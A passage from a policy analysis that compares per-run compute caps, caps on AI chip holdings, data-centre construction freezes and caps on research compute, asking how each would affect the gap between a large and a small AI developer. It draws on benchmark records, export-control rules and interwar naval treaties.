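where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until training runs get bigger. With T fixed by law, both firms would eventually stop improving, and Small would catch up. They also give a reason to doubt that this would happen. Researchers may have favoured methods that suit ever bigger runs only because they expected bigger runs, and under a cap they would look for methods that work at the permitted size.

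### How large the lead could become

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose Small's methods become 3 times as efficient each year, and a firm's growth rate rises with its chip holdings to the power 0.1. Large has 100 times as many chips, and 100^0.1 is about 1.58, so Large's efficiency grows by a factor of

3^1.58 ≈ 5.7 a year.

If both firms train at the cap and start with the same methods, Large's lead in effective compute after two years is (5.7 / 3)^2, or about 3.6 times.

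Now suppose Small can copy each of Large's methods four months after Large starts using it. For the first 11 months copying doesn't help, because Small's own methods are better than Large's four-month-old ones. After that Small is better off copying, and Large's lead stays at what it gains in four months, a factor of 5.7^(1/3), or about 1.8.

| Exponent | Large's gain per year | Lead after two years, no copying | Steady lead with copying after four months |
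|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 5.7 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 | 15.8 times | 28 times | 2.5 times |

Copying affects Large's lead more than the exponent does. Without copying, the lead after two years could be anything from small to overwhelming. Copying keeps Large from ever being much more than twice as far ahead, but only if the delay is short. If copying took a year, an exponent of 0.1 would let Large pull ahead for 2.7 years before copying helped Small.

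The exponents are guesses. Cunningham and colleagues suggest checking them by assuming that firms spend their money sensibly, in which case a 1% increase in an input should raise research effort by 1% times that input's share of the research budget. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was mostly compute, the exponent for research effort would be about two-thirds, much higher than 0.1. But the budget-share rule applies to small changes. If it held across a hundredfold difference in chips, and no effort were lost to duplicated work, Large would improve by a factor of about 19 billion a year.

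The example also assumes that Large keeps its advantage in speed. If better methods are harder to find, Large will reach the hard ones first and slow down. In Whitfill and Wu's equation with φ below 1, two firms whose research effort grows equally fast end up improving equally fast, and the efficiency lead settles at

(ratio of research effort)^(λ/(1−φ)).

The exponent here is the first of the three numbers that Cunningham and colleagues multiply, which they put at about 1. So a firm with ten times the effort would end up about ten times as efficient if nobody copied anything. The two-year leads for the two lower exponents are well below tenfold, so this correction probably doesn't change them much.

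### What the record shows

If holdings decide who advances, the developers with the most chips should have the best models. The following scores are on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index as of May 2026, from data published by Epoch AI:

| Developer, in order of chips in use | Model | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
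| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |

The order matches the order of chip holdings, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervals of the first four overlap heavily and Grok 4 is at least seven months older than the others. Different tests also give different orders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026. Anthropic was third in chips at the end of 2025, although it has been adding them very quickly since then.

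The direction of causation is also uncertain, because successful models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company then signed several large contracts for more computing.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a better test because their developers generally use far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models and 8 points lower on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Based on the 6.5-point figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, an 8-point gap corresponds to about a 3.4-fold difference in effective compute.

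Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026 after about 5.8×10^24 FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 about six months earlier with an estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. Grok 4 scored slightly less than Kimi K2.5 with perhaps 5×10^26 FLOP, though Epoch AI calls its compute figures for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much on research compute as OpenAI in the periods that Denain and Wu compared. Its GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, matched GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

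These comparisons probably understate how far behind the followers are. The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. A lag of a few months can also hide a big difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

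Still, this record suggests that chips alone don't decide who advances. If the compute estimates are right, Moonshot's training was nearly nine times as efficient as OpenAI's had been six months earlier. Moonshot has relatively few chips, so it probably didn't find all of that improvement by itself.

The small gap therefore doesn't show that chips matter little for research. In the worked example, copying keeps Small four months behind whether the exponent is 0.05 or 0.2. The lag that Epoch AI measured is evidence of how fast methods and abilities spread. Every frontier developer copies something, so the record can't show how far behind a developer would fall if it copied nothing.

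### How methods and abilities spread

Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) thought this had become the main way improvements spread, because the leading companies had mostly stopped publishing them. OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Improvements also spread through leaks, or when a second team discovers the same method independently.

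Rich companies can also hire the people who have the ideas. Meta owned more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages, so Meta clearly didn't think chips would be enough. Competition for researchers doesn't necessarily favour Large, since some may prefer a small firm where each of them gets more chips. Large has 1,000 researchers and 1,000 H100-equivalents for each, so Small could match that ratio only by limiting itself to ten researchers.

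Distillation can spread a model's abilities without revealing the methods behind them. Anthropic, for example, accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation may also explain part of the open models' efficiency, because their compute figures do not include the training of any larger model they learned from.

A cap could make distillation harder, depending on how the law counts training compute. Under Aguirre's cumulative rule, a model that Small distilled from Large's would inherit Large's training compute. If Large had used its full allowance of 10^26 FLOP, Small's copy would start at the cap, and even a short training run would put it over. The rule that best prevents Large from building one run on another would therefore also block one way for Small to catch up, though it would not stop Small from copying Large's ideas.

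Secrecy could lengthen the delay. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and a competitor cannot distil a model it cannot access. Toner and colleagues warn that faster progress may widen the gap between AI companies' internal systems and those available to the public. Comparisons between released models, like those above, would miss such a lead.

### Why efficiency gains reach large investors first

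As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But small firms may not benefit most from cheaper training.

But better methods and cheaper chips also let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model than before, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. When methods improve, a small firm may reach last year's best performance, while a big investor uses the same methods with far more compute and moves further ahead. New abilities, including any dangerous ones, would therefore appear first at the biggest investors and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues expect exceptions where better performance stops being useful. For example, recognising handwritten digits was practically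 solved by the early 2000s, so the leaders had little room to improve and others could catch up.

A per-run cap removes the main reason for this pattern. Without one, Large's biggest run could be 100 times the size of Small's. If both used the same methods and efficiency tripled every year, Small would need 4.2 years to match a model that Large could train today. With a cap that both can reach, better methods benefit them equally, and spending more than the cost of a run at the cap no longer buys a bigger model. Performance can still rise under the cap, unlike in digit recognition, where it reached a limit, so there is always a new result that one of them could reach first.

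Pilz and colleagues also argue that access to the methods themselves is unequal, and this argument still holds. Large investors can afford big teams and attract top researchers, so they often discover improvements first, and they have good reason to keep them secret. Under a cap, Large would still tend to develop new abilities first, but its lead would last only as long as it kept its improvements secret, perhaps four months instead of four years.

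That comparison assumes that Small can train at the cap about as quickly as Large. This is false at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, where a run takes Small about 290 days and Large 90. If Small also gets each method four months late, its newest model uses methods more than ten months older than those in Large's. At an exponent of 0.1, Large's finished models would then keep a lead of about 4.6 times in effective compute, instead of 1.8 times. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Small could complete a run in three days, so only the delay in copying would remain.

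Large would also keep its advantage in running models. Pilz and colleagues expect that big investors can deploy more copies, or faster ones, even after others have matched their models' performance. They suggest using those copies to defend against attacks by weaker models, though Large could just as well use them to develop its next training method.

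## Caps on total chip holdings

A holdings cap limits how many AI chips one company may own or use, so it directly narrows the gap between Large and Small. If the cap were 100,000 H100-equivalents, Large would have to give up nine-tenths of its chips, and its advantage would fall from 100:1 to 10:1.

Large would then have about 1.25×10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 12 runs at the per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP instead of 125. If Large and Small each did one run at the cap, Large would have 46 times as much compute left over as Small, down from about 500 times. If Large still spent half its compute on research and a tenth of that on final runs, those runs would get about 6×10^25 FLOP in total. That is below the per-run cap, so the cap would no longer constrain Large unless it gave up some experiments to do a larger final run.

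The earlier example of Large's growing lead in effective compute, in which the exponent sets how strongly chips speed up research, changes as follows:

| Exponent | Holdings cap | Lead after two years, no copying | Steady lead with copying after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 100,000 H100e | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | none | 28 times | 2.5 times |
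| 0.2 | 100,000 H100e | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |

The cap changes little if companies quickly copy each other's methods, but far more if they keep them secret. In either case, it narrows the gap by slowing Large down. Small speeds up only if it gets some of the chips that Large gives up.

### What to count

A law could state the limit in chips, electrical power or FLOP/s. Chips are the easiest to count, but newer ones are faster. If Large replaced 100,000 H100s with 100,000 chips twice as fast, and Small couldn't afford to do the same, the gap would grow back to 20:1. Inspectors can estimate a site's power use from outside, but newer chips also do more work per watt, so a limit on power would also allow more computing as chips improve.

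A limit on FLOP/s, which is what H100-equivalents measure, avoids this. Scher and colleagues also give the H100's speed in total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export rules:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

An H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so a limit of 100,000 H100e is about 1.58 billion TPP. Many chips do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying by the number of bits gives about the same TPP for both.

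Peak speed leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The treaty draft therefore also includes memory in its criteria for which clusters need monitoring. A holdings cap could do the same. Otherwise, a firm might stay under the cap by buying chips with modest peak speed and a lot of memory to run its research agents.

A regulator that wants to limit what AI can do would have to keep lowering a cap on total holdings as training methods improve, just as it would with a per-run cap. This matters less if the regulator only wants to keep Large from pulling away from Small, because better methods help both firms once both have them.

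### Whose chips count

The cap has to apply to the company that uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs and a limit on ownership would hardly affect them. It would restrict the cloud companies instead. Under an ownership cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Google would have to sell 98% of its roughly 5 million, and OpenAI could then rent the 1.7 million it was using from 17 or more separate owners.

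Export controls already have this problem. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents. The review found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services, without importing any hardware.

Under a limit on use, cloud companies would have to report how much capacity each customer has. Lawmakers would also have to choose between capping use at any moment and capping the yearly average. With a yearly average, Large could rent 1.2 million H100e for one month and, in principle, finish a run at the per-run cap in under three days. That wouldn't give it any more compute for the year, so an average seems enough to limit a research advantage. A cap on use at any moment would be easier to check, since inspectors could compare it with the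 chips they see.

AI developers sometimes rent chips from other AI developers, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. Counting those chips against Anthropic's cap alone makes sense, because SpaceXAI can't run experiments on hardware it has rented out.

Large could also split itself into ten companies with 100,000 H100e each. If they shared staff and results, their research would continue much as before, and each could train its own models at the per-run cap. A holdings cap would therefore have to apply to the combined chips of all companies under common control. Even then, Large could pay an independent laboratory to run experiments and send it the results. Counting the chips of every research partner would stop this, but it would also stop small firms from pooling their experiments, which may be their best way to keep up with Large.

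### Keeping track of the chips

The hardware articles of Scher and colleagues' treaty draft don't cap total chip holdings, but they contain most of the other provisions a cap would need. They cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared, monitored sites. They would also submit a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days.

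Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The treaty would bar governments from splitting up a cluster to get below the threshold, and bar anyone from rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

Companies would keep their chips under this plan. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Large and Small would both have to register all their chips, and the ratio of their holdings would still be 100:1.

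Scher and colleagues think that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To double its allowance by hiding another 100,000 H100e, Large would need about a hundred secret sites of 1,000 each. It would have to build and staff all of them without any employee reporting it, and that secrecy seems unlikely to last.

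The draft also allows the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. That would not limit anyone's share of those chips. Scarcity would raise prices, and Large could outbid Small for the chips that factories were still allowed to make.

### Chips already above the limit

Large would start 900,000 H100e over the cap. Destroying the excess chips would waste about $28 billion of hardware at 2025 prices. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, so taxpayers might have to cover much of the loss.

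A forced sale would cost less and help Small more. Small could buy 90,000 H100e for about $2.8 billion, or less if the sale depressed prices, and reach the limit. But the same number of chips would still be running, so a government that wanted to slow AI development as a whole would gain little.

The slowest option is to let Large keep its chips but forbid it from buying or renting more until its holdings fall below the limit. AI chips typically last only a few years, so this might work without compensating Large. Meanwhile, Large would keep most of its advantage, possibly through the years in which AI takes over much of the research.

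### Ceilings by country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to a holdings cap. It set ceilings for countries and for some companies and, with some exceptions, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. About twenty close allies would have faced few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries of concern could have expected refusal. According to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), officials would normally have approved licences for many of the remaining countries until each reached its ceiling.

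That ceiling was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100e, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a government could double its ceiling by aligning its export controls and its energy and security policies with America's. The doubled ceiling, 1.58 billion TPP, happens to equal the holdings cap in the example.

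These quotas applied to exports over a set period. They did not limit the chips a country already had or made itself, and they did not divide a country's quota among its companies, so one firm could have taken most of it.

Companies that met strict security standards could build beyond the country quotas. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* describes an early version of the limits on these companies, from a December 2024 draft. A company from the United States or a close ally could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside that group of countries, and at most 10% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Clusters abroad could grow from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 320,000 in early 2027, which the drafters intended to be about a year behind the largest clusters. Some figures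 changed before publication, including the country ceiling for 2025, which was only about 32,000 H100e in the draft.

A percentage limit does not make companies' chip holdings more equal. Under the draft's 10% rule, Large could place 100,000 H100e in one such country and Small 1,000. The rule was meant to keep the biggest clusters in the United States and allied countries, where a company could have as many chips as it could afford.

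Chip companies objected that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Transformer doubted this, because Chinese chips were much worse and China couldn't make enough even for itself. Dodge and Hochberg report that the Commerce Department, under the new administration, rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying that it would have "stifled American innovation".

A later American policy limits exports of certain chips to China to 50% of the amount sold to American customers, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent*. This ceiling rises as American companies buy more, so it limits China's purchases relative to American ones instead of limiting their total. A holdings cap could also be relative, for example by forbidding any developer to use more than ten times as many chips as the median developer. It would then need no adjustment for faster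 hardware, though Large could raise the limit by helping its mid-sized competitors expand.

### A freeze on new data centres

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards. Their main concerns were electricity prices, pollution and the effects of AI on workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance because most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea.

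Its prospects have improved somewhat since then. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats, including the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, called for Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But President Trump wants more data centres and could veto the bill.

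A construction freeze would preserve existing shares. Large would still have 1,000,000 H100e and Small 10,000, and Small could no longer catch up by building more. The effect also depends heavily on when the freeze starts. A freeze at the end of 2023 might have left OpenAI with about a seventeenth of the chips it was using two years later. A freeze today would let OpenAI keep the chips it has added since then and prevent newcomers from building enough to match them.

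It also wouldn't freeze computing power. Companies could replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings, up to the limit of the buildings' power supply, and those with the most money could do this first. The share of computing power each developer uses could also change, because developers could still rent from one another and from cloud companies. But with no new buildings, rents would probably rise, which would favour developers that own their chips or have long contracts. American companies could also build abroad.

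### Duties for large developers

A government could instead regulate large developers without limiting their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies, as rules for banks and insurers do, and should depend less on the properties of individual models. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a threshold. A $1 billion threshold, for example, would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not MiniMax or Z.ai.

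They criticise model thresholds such as the one in SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As compute gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold. Products also combine several models with other software and varying amounts of computing, so one model's training compute is a weaker guide to what the whole system can do. They add that some risks have nothing to do with any particular model, such as those from the handling of secret algorithms or from an employee sabotaging safety-critical systems inside the company.

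This argument applies well to a per-run cap, which doesn't cover Large's experiments or its internal agents. An entity-based law could require Large to report both. But Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how light or strict the duties would be, and they propose no ceiling on chips, so Large could comply and keep all 1,000,000 H100e. Strict duties might even strengthen Large's position by discouraging smaller firms from growing past the threshold.

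Still, a holdings cap would need many of the same provisions as an entity-based law, such as a definition of the company that includes its affiliates and a duty to disclose its compute. A legislature could pass the entity-based law first and decide on a cap once it had reliable figures on companies' compute.

### Battleships and cruisers

Naval treaties between the world wars offer a precedent for capping the size of each item but not the number. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and also capped the total tonnage of each country's battle fleet. HistClo's *Washington Naval Confrence (1921-22)* gives the totals as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

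Cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships, had only a per-ship limit. Each could displace at most 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, according to the lecture *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* confirms that there was no limit on how many a navy could have.

The maximum size soon became the normal size, and the powers began a new race to build cruisers, as the reference article *Treaty Cruiser* describes. A navy that built smaller cruisers would have faced opponents with ships built to the limit.

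Britain thought it needed seventy cruisers to protect its empire and was legally free to keep them. But according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, it could not afford seventy ships of the maximum size, so it pressed for a lower limit per ship at later conferences. Small is in a similar position under a per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP. It may train as many models as it likes, but it has barely enough compute for one run a year at the cap, so it would prefer a lower one.

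The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added the missing caps on total tonnage. The cruiser figures below come from *The London Naval Conference of 1930* (2012), and the others come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

| Limit | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cruisers, tons | 339,000 | 323,500 | 208,850 |
| Heavy cruisers, number | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
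| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty also limited each destroyer to 1,850 tons and 5-inch guns, so that no navy could build a bigger ship and call it a destroyer. A holdings cap has a similar labeling problem, because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues therefore count the capacity of any chips that could train or run AI.

Some of the new totals were higher than the existing fleets. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* notes that the United States then started a building programme to use up its cruiser allowance. A holdings cap set above what most developers have could similarly become a target for them to build up to, especially if they feared that a later law would freeze their holdings.

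Japan wanted the same total tonnage limits as Britain and the United States and left the next round of talks when it didn't get them. The Second London Treaty of 1936 dropped those limits but kept limits on individual ships, including 8,000 tons for a cruiser, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2019). Limits on totals may be harder to sustain because they fix each party's rank. A holdings cap that is the same for every company would avoid Japan's complaint, but the biggest companies would have the most reason to oppose it and the most money to lobby against it.

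Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent to show that governments have accepted limits low enough to make them scrap ships, and that they have given each other inventories of their fleets. They do not draw a parallel between cruisers and training runs. According to a MIRI researcher's talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, such comparisons show that governments have done similar things before, but not that an AI treaty would be easy.

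The comparison with cruisers seems sound in that a limit on size moves competition to numbers, but it understates the problem. Experiments on Large's spare chips improve its next model, whereas a cruiser does not help design a better cruiser. A company can also copy a finished model for free and run it on all its chips, while each additional cruiser costs as much as the last.

The naval case was more serious in other ways. Ten cruisers are roughly ten times as useful as one for patrolling an empire, but ten models trained at the cap are usually much less than ten times as useful as one, unless each serves a different field. Enforcement was also simpler, since warships are large, take years to build, belong to governments and, unlike chips, can't be rented by the hour.

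### Developers in other countries

A cap in one country would not apply to developers in others. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with a warning that a construction freeze would amount to surrendering to China.

The lower a unilateral American cap, the more of the country's lead over China it would give up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts America's total compute at about ten times China's. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100e, so all Chinese companies combined would have less than 2 million. An American limit of 1,000,000 H100e per developer would have reduced three companies' holdings at the end of 2025, but probably left each with at least as much compute as any Chinese developer. With a limit of 100,000, a single well-funded Chinese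 company could easily overtake all of them.

A limit as low as the one in the example would therefore need China's agreement. Dodge and Hochberg think such an agreement would be worthless, because the United States would obey it and China would cheat. They argue that verification is impossible with AI, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change. They also argue that GPU-hours are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They say an AI model wrote most of the section containing this argument.

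The point about legal briefs and phishing is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but it is weaker against a cap on chips, because chips can be counted whatever they are computing. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy, stricter export controls to deny China chips, also depends on knowing where chips go. They do show that current enforcement is poor. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A treaty would need much better tracking, probably starting at the factory. Tracking chips from the factory is feasible for now because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

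### Service to customers

A cap on total holdings limits the chips a company uses to serve customers as well as those it uses for research. If Large used half its chips for customers, a cap of 100,000 H100e would cut the number serving them from 500,000 to 50,000. At 54 tokens a second per chip, Large could produce about 230 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day instead of 2.3 billion. Customers would face higher prices or long waits unless other companies took over the work.

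Large would also have to choose between using its chips to serve customers and using them for experiments. It might keep serving customers because they provide its revenue, and its research would then shrink by more than nine-tenths. If it expected a large reward for being first, it would instead restrict access to its best model and use most of its chips for research. In that case, the cap would reduce public access to AI more than it reduced Large's research.

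Large could avoid the choice by licensing its finished models to cloud companies, which would run them on their own chips and sell the answers. If those chips counted toward the cloud companies' caps, the cloud companies would soon reach the limit too. If inference by an outside provider were exempt, Large could use all of its 100,000 H100e for research, twice as many as if it also served customers. Small could do the same with its 10,000, so the ratio of their research chips would stay at 10:1.

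But Large could then buy inference from those providers for its own research agents, which would restore much of the capacity that the cap had removed. Providers would have to report what Large bought, and the regulator would have to count it toward Large's cap. An exemption for customer service inside the company has the same weakness. Large could switch its chips from customers to experiments overnight, so someone would have to check what the chips were doing.

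## Caps on experiment compute

An experiment cap limits how much compute a company may use for research. A company with large chip holdings could keep all its chips and go on serving its customers, which a holdings cap would make difficult. But to enforce an experiment cap, inspectors need to know what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

### Shares and budgets

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace" (control the speed of) automated AI research. In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers several options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could be required to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

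A longer-lasting option is to fix how each company divides its compute. It would have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for private research, including experiments, AI agents and final training runs.

For Large, 5% is 50,000 H100e, or about 6×10^26 FLOP a year, and for Small it is 500 H100e, or about 6×10^24 FLOP a year. If Large ran no experiments, it could still use this compute to train six models a year at the per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP, while Small would need 16 years to train one. Both firms lose the same proportion of their research compute, so the ratio of Large's research compute to Small's stays at 100:1.

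A compute budget sets an amount instead of a share. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes one that resets at regular intervals, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. A regulator could enforce it by allocating cloud computing centrally, or with counters built into the chips.

If every company could use at most 10^26 FLOP a year for research, the limit would be 0.8% of Large's compute and 80% of Small's. This would eliminate the gap in permitted research compute, but Small might not use its whole allowance because it also has customers to serve. The table assumes that neither firm uses more than half its compute for research.

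| Rule | Large, FLOP a year | Small, FLOP a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.25×10^27 | 6.25×10^25 | 100:1 |
| Share of 5% | 6.25×10^26 | 6.25×10^24 | 100:1 |
| Budget of 10^27 | 10^27 | 6.25×10^25 | 16:1 |
| Budget of 10^26 | 10^26 | 6.25×10^25 | 1.6:1 |
| Budget of 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 1:1 |

These budgets include final training runs. A firm with 10^26 FLOP a year would have nothing left for experiments after a single run at the per-run cap. If it used a tenth of its budget on its final run, it would train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the per-run cap would not constrain it.

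A cap set as a share of a company's chips also allows more compute as its holdings grow. If Large's holdings grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, then in about 20 months 5% of its chips would provide as much compute as it now uses for research. A budget in FLOP stays fixed until the regulator changes it, although better methods still make each FLOP more useful.

A law could also base each company's limit on its past spending. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting spending on research compute to zero, or to 10% of compute spending at the end of 2026. Applying the 10% to each company's own spending would stop research compute from growing but keep the ratio at 100:1.

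*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a per-run cap as a backstop against evasion. Because the tax rate rises with the amount of compute, the tax would fall mainly on Large and narrow the gap even if neither firm reached the cap. The paper favours caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate, rather than a fixed pause, because nobody can know in advance exactly when a pause would do the most good.

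An allocation rule could also narrow the gap, depending on its details. Large would have to publish the results of safety work done on 250,000 H100e, five times as many as it kept for private research. Small could use any better training methods from that work. Because the proposal concerns frontier companies, a law might also exempt Small. If Small then used all 10,000 of its chips for research, Large would have only five times as many for private research.

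Without an exemption, the 70% minimum might be hard on newcomers, because a company with no customers could do hardly any research unless it gave inference away.

### How much compute new methods have needed

Whether a cap slows progress depends on how much compute it takes to find a better method. Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. He chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

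For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train each model for the paper that introduced it, then added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. The team that invented the Transformer, for example, trained all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together have less than a tenth of the peak speed of an H100.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s | Time on all of Small's chips |
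|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splitting text into tokens | 9×10^18 | 0.02 | 2 seconds |
| Transformer (2017) | network design | 4×10^19 | 0.09 | 10 seconds |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeping values inside the network stable | 1.4×10^20 | 0.15 | 35 seconds |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreading training over many chips | negligible | 51 | negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | reducing memory traffic | 6.2×10^20 | 2.6 | under 3 minutes |

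Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no training compute. Many such methods are faster ways of computing exactly the same result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. The methods may still need a lot of hardware for a short time, as ZeRO did.

About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, he expects American export controls to do little to slow it in rival countries.

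Barnett weights every innovation equally, but this probably doesn't make the conclusion too strong. Gundlach and colleagues attribute nearly three-quarters of the efficiency gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer, which was among the innovations that took the least compute to develop.

However, new methods are requiring more compute over time. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP needed grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and the hardware needed by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

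If innovations take that much compute, the choice between shares and budgets matters a lot for Small. A 5% share would give Large enough compute for about 600 median innovations a year and Small enough for six. Small's 500 research chips would be half the hardware used for a median innovation, so it would have to run each experiment for longer. An equal budget of 10^26 FLOP a year would be enough for 100 median innovations at each firm, but Small would have to use most of its chips for research.

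Barnett cautions that his figures understate the compute used, because published papers leave out many failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale. But he also notes that the researchers had little reason to save compute, and that under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. His study also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, which may require quite different amounts of compute.

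Another problem is that Barnett compares each innovation with the cap separately. A company allowed only GPT-2's training compute each year could not have developed every innovation in the half of the list that needed the least compute, let alone tested the ideas that failed. This problem matters less for the world as a whole, because many teams found these methods and each would have had its own compute allowance.

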